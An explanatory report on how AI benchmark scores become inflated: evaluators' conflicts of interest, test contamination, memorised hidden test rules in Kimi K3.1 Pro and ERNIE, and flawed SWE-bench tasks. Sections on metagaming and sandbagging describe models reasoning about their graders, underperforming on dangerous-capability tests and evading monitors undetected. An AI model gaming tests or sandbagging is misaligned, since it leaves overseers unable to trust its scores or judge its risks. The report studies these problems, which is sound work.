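# When evaluators and overseers benefit from inflated AI performance scores

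## Who scores AI systems, and who gains from a high score

Developers, or labs, are the companies and research groups that build artificial intelligence (AI) models. They test their models to find out what the models can do, and many of the results they publish come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare AI systems. For example, it might have a few thousand exam questions, with the share of right answers as the score. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by their scores.

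A lot of money has followed benchmark scores. According to John Pavlus in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), a speech benchmark from the US defence research agency DARPA showed in 1987 that the best AI of the day could not beat simple statistical methods, which helped bring on a long slump in which funding dried up. Funding returned after a neural network won by a wide margin in 2012 on ImageNet, an image-sorting benchmark. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 studies, lists where the European Union's AI Act also relies on benchmarks, including in deciding which general-purpose models carry systemic risk.

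The people who score AI systems often gain from good scores. Some work for the developer, and others depend on it for access or income. These incentives may lead them to leave inflated scores uncorrected, making a system look more capable or safer than it is.

### One release and the people who scored it

On September 1, 2026, the US developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, a general-purpose language model, and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users. It also published a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which runs to more than 200 pages, shows how many parties help score one model.

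| Job | Who did it for this release | What a good result offers them |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the tests | Anthropic for its internal tests; outside groups for third-party benchmarks | Anthropic: sales. Outside authors: publicity, reputation and funding |
| Judging answers by hand | Crowd workers, through data-work platforms | Wages, and more work from a satisfied client |
| Running the tests | Mostly Anthropic's own staff; some external evaluators | Staff: a kept deadline. Outsiders: reputation, further access, in some cases fees |
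| Publishing the scores | Anthropic | Sales, investment, reputation |
| Deciding on release | Anthropic, with input from external testers | Revenue from the launch date onwards |
| Showing compliance | Anthropic, under Californian and EU rules | Regulatory clearance |

The right-hand column lists what each position offers to whoever holds it. It is no finding about the people who worked on this release.

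An evaluator produces, runs or judges tests of an AI system, and may work inside or outside the developer. An overseer, such as a release manager, a safety board or a regulator, is supposed to act on the results. Anthropic did most of both jobs here. Its staff ran most of the tests, and the company then judged whether the results crossed the danger thresholds in its own safety policy. Other organisations ran the remaining tests, which are called third-party evaluations.

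The crowd workers in the table are raters, people who judge AI answers for pay or as volunteers. When a rater picks the better of two answers, the choice becomes preference data, which developers can use to rank models, train them, or both. They can also use this data to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers raters would prefer. Those predictions then guide the main model's training. Volunteers do similar work on Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes.

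Outside test authors have a less obvious stake in high scores than the developer does. *VERA-MH* (2026), which presents a safety test for mental-health chatbots, describes benchmarks as a way to win publicity and funding, especially when the test and a new model come out together. That timing can be harmless, since a new model may have abilities that no older test covers. But a model may also top a new test because its developer had the test during training.

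The developer's main gain from a high score is commercial. Anthropic's launch page *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) includes performance claims, prices and a safety statement. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get one high score on ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark.

Buyers struggle to check any of this. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) treats AI capability as a credence good, which is economists' term for something whose quality is hard for the buyer to judge even after paying, like a car repair. Regulators are not much better able to check, because they too mostly see leaderboards, technical reports, audits and news of incidents. Even competitors use each other's numbers. For example, Anthropic took most of its figures for other companies' models from those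 companies' own publications or from public leaderboards.

### Goodhart's law, and three ways to get a misleading score

Once money depends on a score, people look for the easiest way to raise it, which is often not the way the test's author had in mind. This is usually called Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". If a school pays teachers by exam results, they will give pupils more exam practice, and after a while parents can infer less from the results about what the pupils know.

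Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give a compact way to write down what goes wrong. They set a system's score s equal to

s = q + ξ + ε/B

where q is the quality that the public cares about and cannot see, ξ is a steady bias, ε is random noise, and B is the validity of the benchmark. A poor benchmark (low B) makes scores jumpy, but the jumps go both ways. Inflation is a matter of ξ, the part that stays put when someone repeats the test. Goodhart's law predicts that ξ will grow as more people work on the score.

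AI scores can become inflated without anyone planning it. Dave and colleagues simulated a market of AI companies, customers, funders and a regulator, in which the companies learn from experience which spending raises their scores fastest. A gap opened between benchmark scores and customer satisfaction, although the researchers had not programmed the companies to game the benchmarks. The gap appeared only when benchmarks weighted skills differently from customers and chasing benchmark scores brought rewards sooner than serving customers. This is only a simulation, and the researchers say their modelling choices partly define the gap. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every inflated score is deliberate.

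Gaming means raising a score without raising the quality it should measure. Sometimes the model itself does this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "metagaming" for a model's written reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. The term "oversight gaming" refers to the worse case, where the model acts on that reasoning and so undermines what the test result was supposed to mean.

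Developers sometimes inflate their own models' scores. A company can test N versions of a model and publish only the highest score, which is called best-of-N selection. It can also let a benchmark's questions or answers into the training data. This contamination often happens by accident, since training data includes much of the public internet. The standard defence is a held-out test, whose material stays secret from developers. The best-known admission of score inflation concerns Meta's Llama 4, released in 2025. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

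Both kinds of gaming are hard to keep up when an evaluator looks for them and reports them. They persist when the evaluator does not look, or looks but keeps quiet, which is a separate failure from the gaming itself. When a developer tests its own model, the company may be responsible for both the gaming and the failure to expose it, though different employees may commit each. Many benchmark scores are also hard to check. Eriksson and colleagues cite an analysis in which only four of 24 leading language-model benchmarks came with scripts for reproducing the results, so checking scores on the other 20 would have meant rebuilding the test first. No more than ten of the 24 had repeated runs or a report of statistical significance.

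### When the welcome score is a low one

On a test of skill, a developer wants a high score. On a test of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon, the incentive changes sign, because a high score brings duties and costs. An inflated score on such a test is one that is too low, since it makes the system look safer than it is. (Tests of safe conduct keep the ordinary sign. Nobody at a lab minds a high rate of refusing criminal requests.)

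A high score can place heavy demands on a developer. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", a level of cyberattack ability in the company's own safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company responded by isolating and encrypting the model more strictly and constantly monitoring its work. It also extended monitoring to customers' use of the model with tools, at what it called significant compute cost. At first, OpenAI allowed only a group of testers to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. The company would not have needed many of these measures if the model had scored lower.

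OpenAI reported the high score despite its incentive to report a low one. But an alarming score on a hacking test is also an advertisement for a very capable model, and OpenAI introduced Astra in the same announcement as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. A developer can therefore have reasons to want both a high and a low score on the same test.

Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, is technically feasible. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers successfully prompted leading models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping up their scores on harmless ones. In trials that pushed Astra to evade its monitors, OpenAI found that the model could underperform undetected. These experiments are not evidence that any developer has used a fake low score to escape a rule.

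A developer can get a low danger rating more easily through how it interprets the result. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards could run online influence campaigns, and the model scored within the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test seemed too easy to tell strong models apart. Those may be good reasons, but an outsider would want to know whether the company would have raised the same objections to a reassuringly low score.

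The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related complaint about Anthropic's next model in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He agreed with Anthropic that the model fell short of the company's higher threshold for biological risk, and he thinks most such decisions turn out well. But he wanted to know what higher number would have reached the threshold. If a developer doesn't set that number beforehand, outsiders can't show afterwards that the developer changed it.

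### A simple model of silence

Suppose an evaluator suspects that a score is inflated. Let G be the benefit the evaluator would lose by reporting it, such as a contract, a bonus, a launch date, or early access to the next model. Let C be the burden of checking and correcting the score, mostly staff time and delay. Let p be the chance that outsiders find out anyway, and L the evaluator's loss if they do.

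Reporting costs G + C for certain. Silence costs L with probability p, so p × L on average. The evaluator gains from silence when

G + C > p × L.

If, for illustration, G = 10, C = 2 and L = 40, reporting brings a loss of 12 and silence an expected loss of 40p. Silence has the smaller expected loss when p is below 12/40, or 0.3. Only the proportions between the numbers matter. Halving G lowers the cut-off to 0.175, and doubling L instead lowers it to 0.15. If L is only 10, silence has the smaller loss even when exposure is certain, because 10 is less than 12.

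The gain from a high score need not be money. When METR (2026), an outside group that tests AI models, assessed Mythos 5.2 before release, it worked under an unpaid agreement. It drafted its own summary, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. METR had no fee to lose, but access matters a great deal to a group that exists to test new models, and the developer grants it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites earlier work on how researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that legal risk, real or perceived, can lead evaluators to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions.

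So far we have assumed that the evaluator more or less knows something is wrong. A vague doubt is probably more common, and it makes silence more attractive. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the score is inflated, and that all of C is spent on checking. An evaluator who checks loses 2 regardless of the result, plus a one-in-ten chance of losing 10, for an expected loss of 3. One who doesn't check has an expected loss of a tenth of 40p, or 4p. The evaluator is therefore better off not checking if p is below 0.75, and without checking has no finding to lie about or hide.

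So no bad intent is needed, since not looking is enough, and no one has to work through the inequality consciously. Auditing researchers have long studied how a stake in the outcome can bias an honest professional's judgment without the professional noticing. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists that work as a starting point and says research is still needed on when, why and how independent AI evaluators give in to pressure. For now, anyone who applies the inequality to AI testing is relying on research from other professions.

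The model treats the evaluator as one person, but in a company the release team may gain G this month and the whole firm may incur L two years later, when half the team has left. It also leaves out the standing an evaluator can earn by reporting bad news, which would make G smaller.

Even without a conflict of interest, checking can fall short, and some bad scores survive because nobody is paid to find them. Esposito and Zhang suppose that a private benchmark producer captures only a fraction α of the value that a valid benchmark creates for everyone. The producer stops spending on validity when one more dollar brings it only a dollar back. If α is a quarter, that last dollar still creates four dollars of value in total.

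### What would count as evidence

Three claims are easy to confuse: that a score is wrong, that the evaluator gained from the error, and that the gain caused the error. A better measurement can show that the score is wrong, and a contract or bonus scheme can show that the evaluator stood to gain. Even with both kinds of evidence, the error may have had another cause.

Scores can be wrong because of honest mistakes or hard technical problems. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra system card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because of a configuration error in the earlier runs, and it recorded the change in a public log. Eriksson and colleagues retell the case of an image model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy but had learned to spot chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers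 removed the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20%. Even an evaluator with no stake in the result could have missed that the original score was badly inflated.

Missing scores are even harder to interpret. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several leading developers no longer report results on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Many top models score above 90 on it, so it barely distinguishes them. That may be why developers stopped reporting it, but cost or marketing strategy could also explain the missing scores. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found developers' own reporting weakest where bad findings could hurt their reputation or attract regulators, as we would expect if they withhold results that could harm them. But interviewees also blamed a lack of meaningful tests and of staff to run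 them, and either would lead to the same gaps in reporting.

The best evidence that an incentive caused inflation would be a comparison in which only the incentive differs. Evaluators with and without a stake, preferably assigned at random, would run the same test on the same systems, and researchers would check whether those with a stake make larger errors in the profitable direction. If that isn't possible, a rule change can provide evidence. If evaluators stop depending on the developer for their fees, and the errors shrink while the tests stay the same, the fees are a likely cause. Such opportunities are rare in AI. Dave and colleagues used simulation partly because questions of this kind concern what would have happened under other arrangements, and experimental data is not always available.

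The direction of errors is weaker evidence, though easier to collect. If honest errors are independent and equally likely to help or hurt the developer, eight in a row should help it once in 256 times. But some technical faults also push scores in one direction. Contamination, for example, mostly raises them. It should also raise scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, where the developer would prefer low ones. If errors raise scores on skill tests but lower them on danger tests, a single technical fault is therefore a poor explanation. Carelessness in drawing out a model's full ability could still produce the low danger scores, so an investigator would want to compare how hard the evaluator tried on each kind of test.

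Records and testimony can settle a single case. For example, a message might show that an evaluator noticed the problem and cited the deadline as the reason to leave it, or drafts might show that a finding disappeared after the client read it. LeCun's remark about Llama 4 is such testimony from a senior insider. It covers what the developer's team did to the results, but not who was supposed to catch it or why they did not.

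## How leaked test questions raise scores

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous training collection. If that collection includes a benchmark question and its answer, the model becomes more likely to give that answer on the test, so its score reflects memory as well as skill.

A little algebra shows how much a leak can add. Let q be the share of questions the model could answer without having seen them, and c the share that leaked. Assume that the model remembers every leaked answer and that the leaked questions are as hard as the rest. It then gets all the leaked questions right and a share q of the others, so

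score = c + (1 − c)q = q + c(1 − q).

Leaks raise a score by c(1 − q), where c is the share of questions that leaked and q is the share the model could answer without the leak. If 40% of a test leaks, a model that could answer half the questions on its own gains 20 points, while one that could answer 95% gains only two. So leaks inflate scores most on hard tests, and an easy test can leak almost completely without changing a good model's score much.

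### How test material gets into training data

Web crawls pick up public benchmarks, often with the answers attached. People also copy benchmark files into their own code repositories and quote the questions in papers, so a developer who excludes the benchmark's official page can still collect the copies. When coding benchmarks take tasks from real software projects, the projects' public code usually includes the fixes. OpenAI stopped using one such benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and gave contamination as one reason in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

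Developers also buy training data or have other models write it. If this data includes reworded test questions, it may give the answers away even though it shares few exact phrases with the originals. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which a fairly small model reached GPT-4's level on a benchmark after training on reworded test questions. A developer could buy such a dataset without knowing that it contains them.

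A held-out test would prevent all of these leaks, but a model may still have seen the answers elsewhere in its training data. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private genetics benchmark with questions written from published case reports. The questions never leaked, but a model trained on the reports may remember the answers. Similarly, a forecasting question tests memory rather than forecasting if the model's training data runs past the date of the event.

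Hidden grading rules can leak too. In many coding benchmarks, an agent (a model that works through a task with tools) receives written instructions, and a program then marks its work using checks the agent has not seen. Those checks are often public. For example, Datacurve's *DeepSWE* (2026), a benchmark of 113 software tasks, is a public download that includes a folder of tests for each task. A model could learn the rules by training on such files. It could also learn them through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. If the benchmark's own tests decide the reward, the model can learn their rules by trial and error without reading them.

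An agent can also find the answers during the test, for example by searching the web or looking through a project's version history. The answers then don't come from the training data, so this isn't contamination in the sense used here, and cleaning that data won't stop it.

### Training on the test and tuning towards it

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "benchleaking" from "benchmaxxing". Benchleaking occurs when a benchmark's own test items enter the training data, as if a pupil had this year's exam paper in advance. Benchmaxxing is tuning a model towards a benchmark without those items, for example by writing similar questions, practising the benchmark's answer format or guessing what its grader rewards. It is closer to practising on last year's papers.

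Tuning is harder to judge than leakage because practice can build real skill. A model that trains on a million new arithmetic problems may get better at arithmetic. Its score is inflated if the improvement disappears outside the benchmark's usual format. Angulo and colleagues cite models that did well on newly written word problems but often failed when someone changed the names or numbers, or added an irrelevant clause. They recommend that evaluators choose such changes before scoring, then report results on both the original and the changed questions.

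A reworded test question is a leak, and a new question built on the same template is tuning. The distinction is clear in principle, but a developer with a very large synthetic dataset may have many questions of both kinds and no easy way to tell them apart.

### What the usual checks can miss

The oldest check for leaked questions is to search the training data for runs of words that also appear in the test. This requires access to that data, which outsiders rarely have, and it misses questions that have been reworded or translated.

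Outsiders can look at how well a model predicts the test questions. Researchers measure this by the model's loss, which is low when the model assigns high probability to the text. Unusually low loss on a benchmark may mean that the model was trained on it, or that the questions are formulaic and easy to predict.

Another way to check for leaked questions is to give the model the first half of a test question and see whether it writes the second half word for word. An exact match suggests that the model saw the question in training, but it may have guessed the ending if the question follows a common pattern, such as a problem about two trains leaving two stations.

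Testing models on newly written replicas of a benchmark avoids the problem of interpreting remembered text. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues compared models' accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, with their accuracy on GSM1k, a new set written to resemble it. If the new problems are no harder, a fall in accuracy suggests that a model had trained on the old ones or on similar ones. Steady accuracy is weaker evidence that it had not. By the algebra above, a model that can solve 95% of the problems without having seen them would lose at most five points on the replica, even if every original had leaked.

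Altered tasks work in a similar way. In October 2026 Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updates the tests to match. They found that small changes sharply reduced the scores of many agents, even though DeepSWE should have been fairly resistant to leaks. The research group Epoch AI notes that DeepSWE's authors wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects concerned.

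Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two Chinese models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These large drops could have come from leaked tasks, from tuning or from changes that made the tasks harder. A model that had certainly never trained on DeepSWE would help separate these causes, because its score should fall only if the altered tasks are harder. The two drops differ by only 2.5 points, too little on 89 tasks to show that one model had overfitted more than the other.

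### Four base models that kept writing

Better evidence of a leak comes from a model that writes out test questions that aren't in its prompt. Qin and colleagues looked for this in four base models. A base model has been through pre-training, the long first stage of learning from raw text, but not post-training, which turns it into a useful assistant. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) presents one of the four as a starting point for other people's training and research, so any test questions that leaked into that model could pass into their models too.

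The researchers gave each model a few solved examples followed by a question from one of 20 benchmarks. Testing software normally stops a model once it has answered, but the researchers removed the stop, and the models went on to produce more questions and answers in the same format. Base models normally do this, but they should be making the questions up. The researchers checked whether any of these questions matched other items in the same test set, excluding the question just asked and the examples in the prompt.

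Under their rule, an item counted as a match only if the model reproduced its complete question, any answer options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer, with no differences except in capitals and spacing. For a programming problem, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, and a different program that worked did not count.

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base met this standard for 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises. It also reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA (a science quiz), 80.1% of GSM8K and 34.6% of GPQA-Main (a set of graduate-level science questions). In one run it answered a HumanEval problem and then wrote out the next four in the order of the test set, including the original author's misspelling "examble". A model is unlikely to do that without having trained on the test. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8% of HumanEval and the same misspelling.

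All four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of the WinoGrande benchmark, but Qin and colleagues do not treat these matches as evidence of leakage. WinoGrande consists of paired sentences that differ by a single word, so a model that sees one sentence can often work out the other.

To see how much the scores depended on leaked items, the researchers recalculated them, counting every matched item as wrong and keeping the total number of items the same. They call the result the Anti-Hack score.

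| Base model | Developer | Share of HumanEval reproduced | Average over 20 benchmarks | Average Anti-Hack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | Baidu | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | Xiaomi | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | Tencent | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | DeepSeek | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. The DeepSeek and Tencent models lose less than two points each, and more than a third of that loss comes from the doubtful WinoGrande matches.

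### Why 3.66 is not ERNIE's real score

ERNIE solved all 164 HumanEval problems in the ordinary test and scored 100. The researchers had matched 158 of those problems, and the Anti-Hack score counts matched problems as wrong. That left six correct answers out of 164, for an Anti-Hack score of 3.66%.

ERNIE's Anti-Hack score, equivalent to solving one simple Python exercise in 27, is a lower bound on its skill. The score counts none of the 158 leaked problems as solved, though ERNIE could probably have solved many of them without having seen them. Tencent's model, which reproduced few of the problems, scored 88.72 on the same benchmark.

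In the earlier notation, the ordinary score is too high by c(1 − q). The Anti-Hack score is (1 − c)q, which is too low by cq. The Anti-Hack score is therefore further from the true score than the ordinary score is for any model that could answer more than half the questions without the leak.

Even the lower bound holds only if the researchers found all the leaks. HumanEval+ uses the same questions as HumanEval, with more thorough tests and its own reference solutions. ERNIE wrote out 98.8% of the questions but matched the reference code for only 6.1% of them, so it kept an Anti-Hack score of 78.66. That score would be 1.22 if reproducing the question alone counted as a match. A model keeps full credit for any leaked question that the matching rule misses, so many such leaks could raise its Anti-Hack score above its true skill.

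Comparing ERNIE's results on matched and unmatched questions within the same benchmark gives a more useful estimate. Readers can calculate these results from the published percentages and test sizes.

| Benchmark | Unmatched questions answered correctly | Matched questions answered correctly | Ordinary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Main | 147 of 293 (50%) | 118 of 155 (76%) | 59.15 |
| GSM8K | 227 of about 263 (86%) | 976 of about 1,056 (92%) | 91.21 |
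| OpenBookQA | 71 of 73 (97%) | 422 of 427 (99%) | 98.60 |
| HumanEval | 6 of 6 | 158 of 158 | 100.00 |

GPQA-Main shows the clearest sign of inflation. ERNIE got about half of the unmatched questions right, close to what the other three models scored on the whole test (between 47.5% and 50.9%). If the matched questions were no easier than the others, the leak added about nine points to ERNIE's score. The same reasoning gives about five points on GSM8K and one on OpenBookQA, even though a far larger share of their questions had leaked. Smaller gains are expected there, since a model that already gets nearly everything right has little room to improve. HumanEval has too few unmatched problems for an estimate.

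These figures may be too low because some of the unmatched questions probably leaked too. ERNIE wrote out 44.6% of the GPQA questions when the researchers did not also require the options and answer. The models may also reproduce some kinds of question more readily than others, and those could be easier or harder than average.

ERNIE's fall to last place in the Anti-Hack ranking is also weaker evidence than it looks. On seven of the 20 benchmarks, strict matching found less than 1% leakage in every model. ERNIE still has the highest average on those seven, at 83.9, against 82.0 for Tencent's model, 80.1 for Xiaomi's and 77.6 for DeepSeek's. Its lead over the runner-up is 1.9 points on those seven and 5.2 on all 20. The seven tests cover different skills from the other 13, so leakage may not explain the whole difference. But ERNIE appears to be a strong model with an exaggerated lead, while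 a reader of the Anti-Hack ranking would think it the weakest of the four.

The exaggeration matters because Baidu used this kind of comparison to promote the model. At the launch on November 5, 2026, Baidu published results that put ERNIE ahead of the same three rivals in several areas and claimed the best performance for its size, the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA* (2026).

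### Hidden rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Test questions can also leak into a model during post-training, and Moonshot's Kimi models offer an unusually good comparison. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), K3.1 Pro has the same base as its predecessor, Kimi K3, and differs mainly in having had much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. If K3.1 Pro repeats test material and K3 does not, the later training is the likely source.

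Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker reported this pattern on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of practical computer tasks for agents, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules* (2026). As Qin and colleagues describe the results, in 23.3% of its attempts K3.1 Pro stated rules that existed only in the hidden tests and treated them as part of its instructions, which K3 never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task so that it contradicted one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept applying the old rule.

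Qin and colleagues ran their own version on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with one attempt per task. A second AI model judged whether the agent had stated a hidden rule that it could not have read in the instructions or found while working. During normal work, K3.1 Pro stated such a rule on nine of 63 tasks, and K3 on one. The researchers also wrote the opening of the models' reasoning so that it began by listing the instructions. K3.1 Pro then stated hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, and K3 on six.

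One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and sets no limits on how high or low each voice may sing. When asked for its instructions, K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Music textbooks give standard ranges for choir voices, so the model might have guessed them, and this example is not conclusive. In another task, K3.1 Pro considered correcting a calculation but decided against it because of an instruction that the task did not include. Its answer fell within the range that the hidden test accepts.

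An automatic judge will sometimes mistake a sensible guess for a remembered rule, and asking a model to list its instructions may encourage it to invent some. But those problems should also affect K3, which produced far fewer matches. The edited task is even stronger evidence, because a model that was only good at guessing would have followed the new instruction. The number of points K3.1 Pro gained is unknown, because it may have stated a hidden rule on some tasks that it would have passed anyway.

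The maintainers of Terminal-Bench designed version 4.0 to reduce problems other than leaks. They adjusted time and computing limits, repaired faulty tasks and removed ones that had become too easy. These changes make scores less noisy, but they would not remove what a model had already learned about the rules of tasks that stayed in the benchmark.

### What a leak can show about its cause

A leak does not show that anyone intended it. Baidu's training data could have included the tests because a web crawler collected them, because a supplier sold Baidu a dataset that nobody checked, or because someone added them to raise the scores. The model's output could look the same in each case.

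Some evidence suggests carelessness. The DeepSeek and Tencent models reproduced less than 10% of every benchmark except WinoGrande, so leaks on ERNIE's scale are evidently avoidable. ERNIE also tended to write out questions in test order, which suggests that its training data included whole test files and not just scattered quotations. A search for exact matches with well-known benchmarks should have found many of these files. But Baidu may have run a poor filter, or none, without intending to keep the tests in.

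Moonshot's intent is also unclear. A collection of reinforcement-learning tasks could include Terminal-Bench items without the people running the training knowing the items' source. To establish intent at either company, an investigator would need records of who supplied the data, what filters the company ran, and whether anyone saw the matches before it published the scores.

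## Why developers keep reporting contaminated benchmarks

A developer that suspects test material has leaked into its model still decides which scores to publish, regardless of how the leak happened. Developers have faced that decision repeatedly with SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that OpenAI helped build, relied on for eighteen months, and then advised everyone to stop using.

### One benchmark for launches and for risk tracking

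The original SWE-bench, from 2023, consists of bug reports and feature requests that programmers had already resolved in 12 public Python projects. A model receives one of these and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own change. Hidden tests check that the change solves the problem and breaks nothing else. The programmers' fix serves as the reference answer.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that many of these tasks were unfair. Three software developers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI removed the 68.3% in which at least one reviewer saw a serious problem. On August 13, 2024, OpenAI and the benchmark's creators published 500 of the remaining tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. Easier tasks might explain some of the increase, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected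 if the reviewers had removed impossible ones.

Developers soon used the benchmark to sell models. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 as "the best model in the world for coding, agents, and computer use", Trilogy AI's *[News Brief] Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.5* led with the model's score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI also used the benchmark in its safety framework, where a low score was reassuring because it was one of several tests of whether a model could act dangerously on its own.

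OpenAI expected leaks from the start. Its launch post warned that models trained on internet text were "likely to be contaminated".

### What OpenAI found in 2026

By early 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each one. It published the results on February 23 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The engineers had found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

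In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests required one particular way of writing the solution. For example, one test fails any solution that lacks a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the request. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the request didn't mention. One request describes a single bug, but its tests also cover two others that the programmers had fixed at the same time. Another 5.1% had assorted other problems.

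OpenAI also tested for contamination by giving GPT-5 the reference answers and up to 15 turns to elicit task details from three other models. Another AI model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID number, reproduced details of the request and the fix, including the line numbers. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix from a fragment of the request. OpenAI concluded that all three had been trained on at least some of the tasks, but it did not publish how many tasks each had memorized, so the results don't show how much their scores were inflated.

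The unfair tests lower scores and the leaks raise them, but the two errors don't simply cancel out. A model that has memorized the original fix can meet requirements that the request left out, so it can pass tests that a better programmer who hadn't seen the fix would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required and the request did not, and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the top score, although the model may have solved some of them by guessing.

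If nobody could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. Later models scored much higher. Vals AI, an outside evaluator, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2% in *SWE-bench Verified*, as of September 1, 2026. Opus 5's score means it passed 485 tasks, which must include at least 67 of the 82. It may have remembered the fixes or become good at guessing what a project's programmers would test for. OpenAI's engineers may also have been too quick to judge tasks impossible, or someone may have repaired the tests since. The total scores aren't enough to tell which of these happened.

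OpenAI audited only the tasks that its own model, o3, didn't solve reliably. That is a sensible way to find impossible tasks, but it is likely to miss tests that accept bad answers. The 59.4% also can't be applied to the other 362 tasks.

### The replacement lasted less than five months

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of coding tasks from the data company Scale AI. The same probe had found fewer and milder leaks there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix.

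OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. By then the top score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken.

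This time the reviewers also found errors that favoured the models. Some tests checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, but the agents did so in only 4.1%.

Here too, a model can pass tasks that are considered broken. The top model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks, but the engineers considered only 482 tasks sound, so it passed at least 105 broken ones. Lenient tests were the main problem in about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 tasks whose main problem was something else.

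### Who kept reporting the scores

OpenAI followed its own advice in April, when the coding results table in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) included SWE-Bench Pro and left out SWE-bench Verified.

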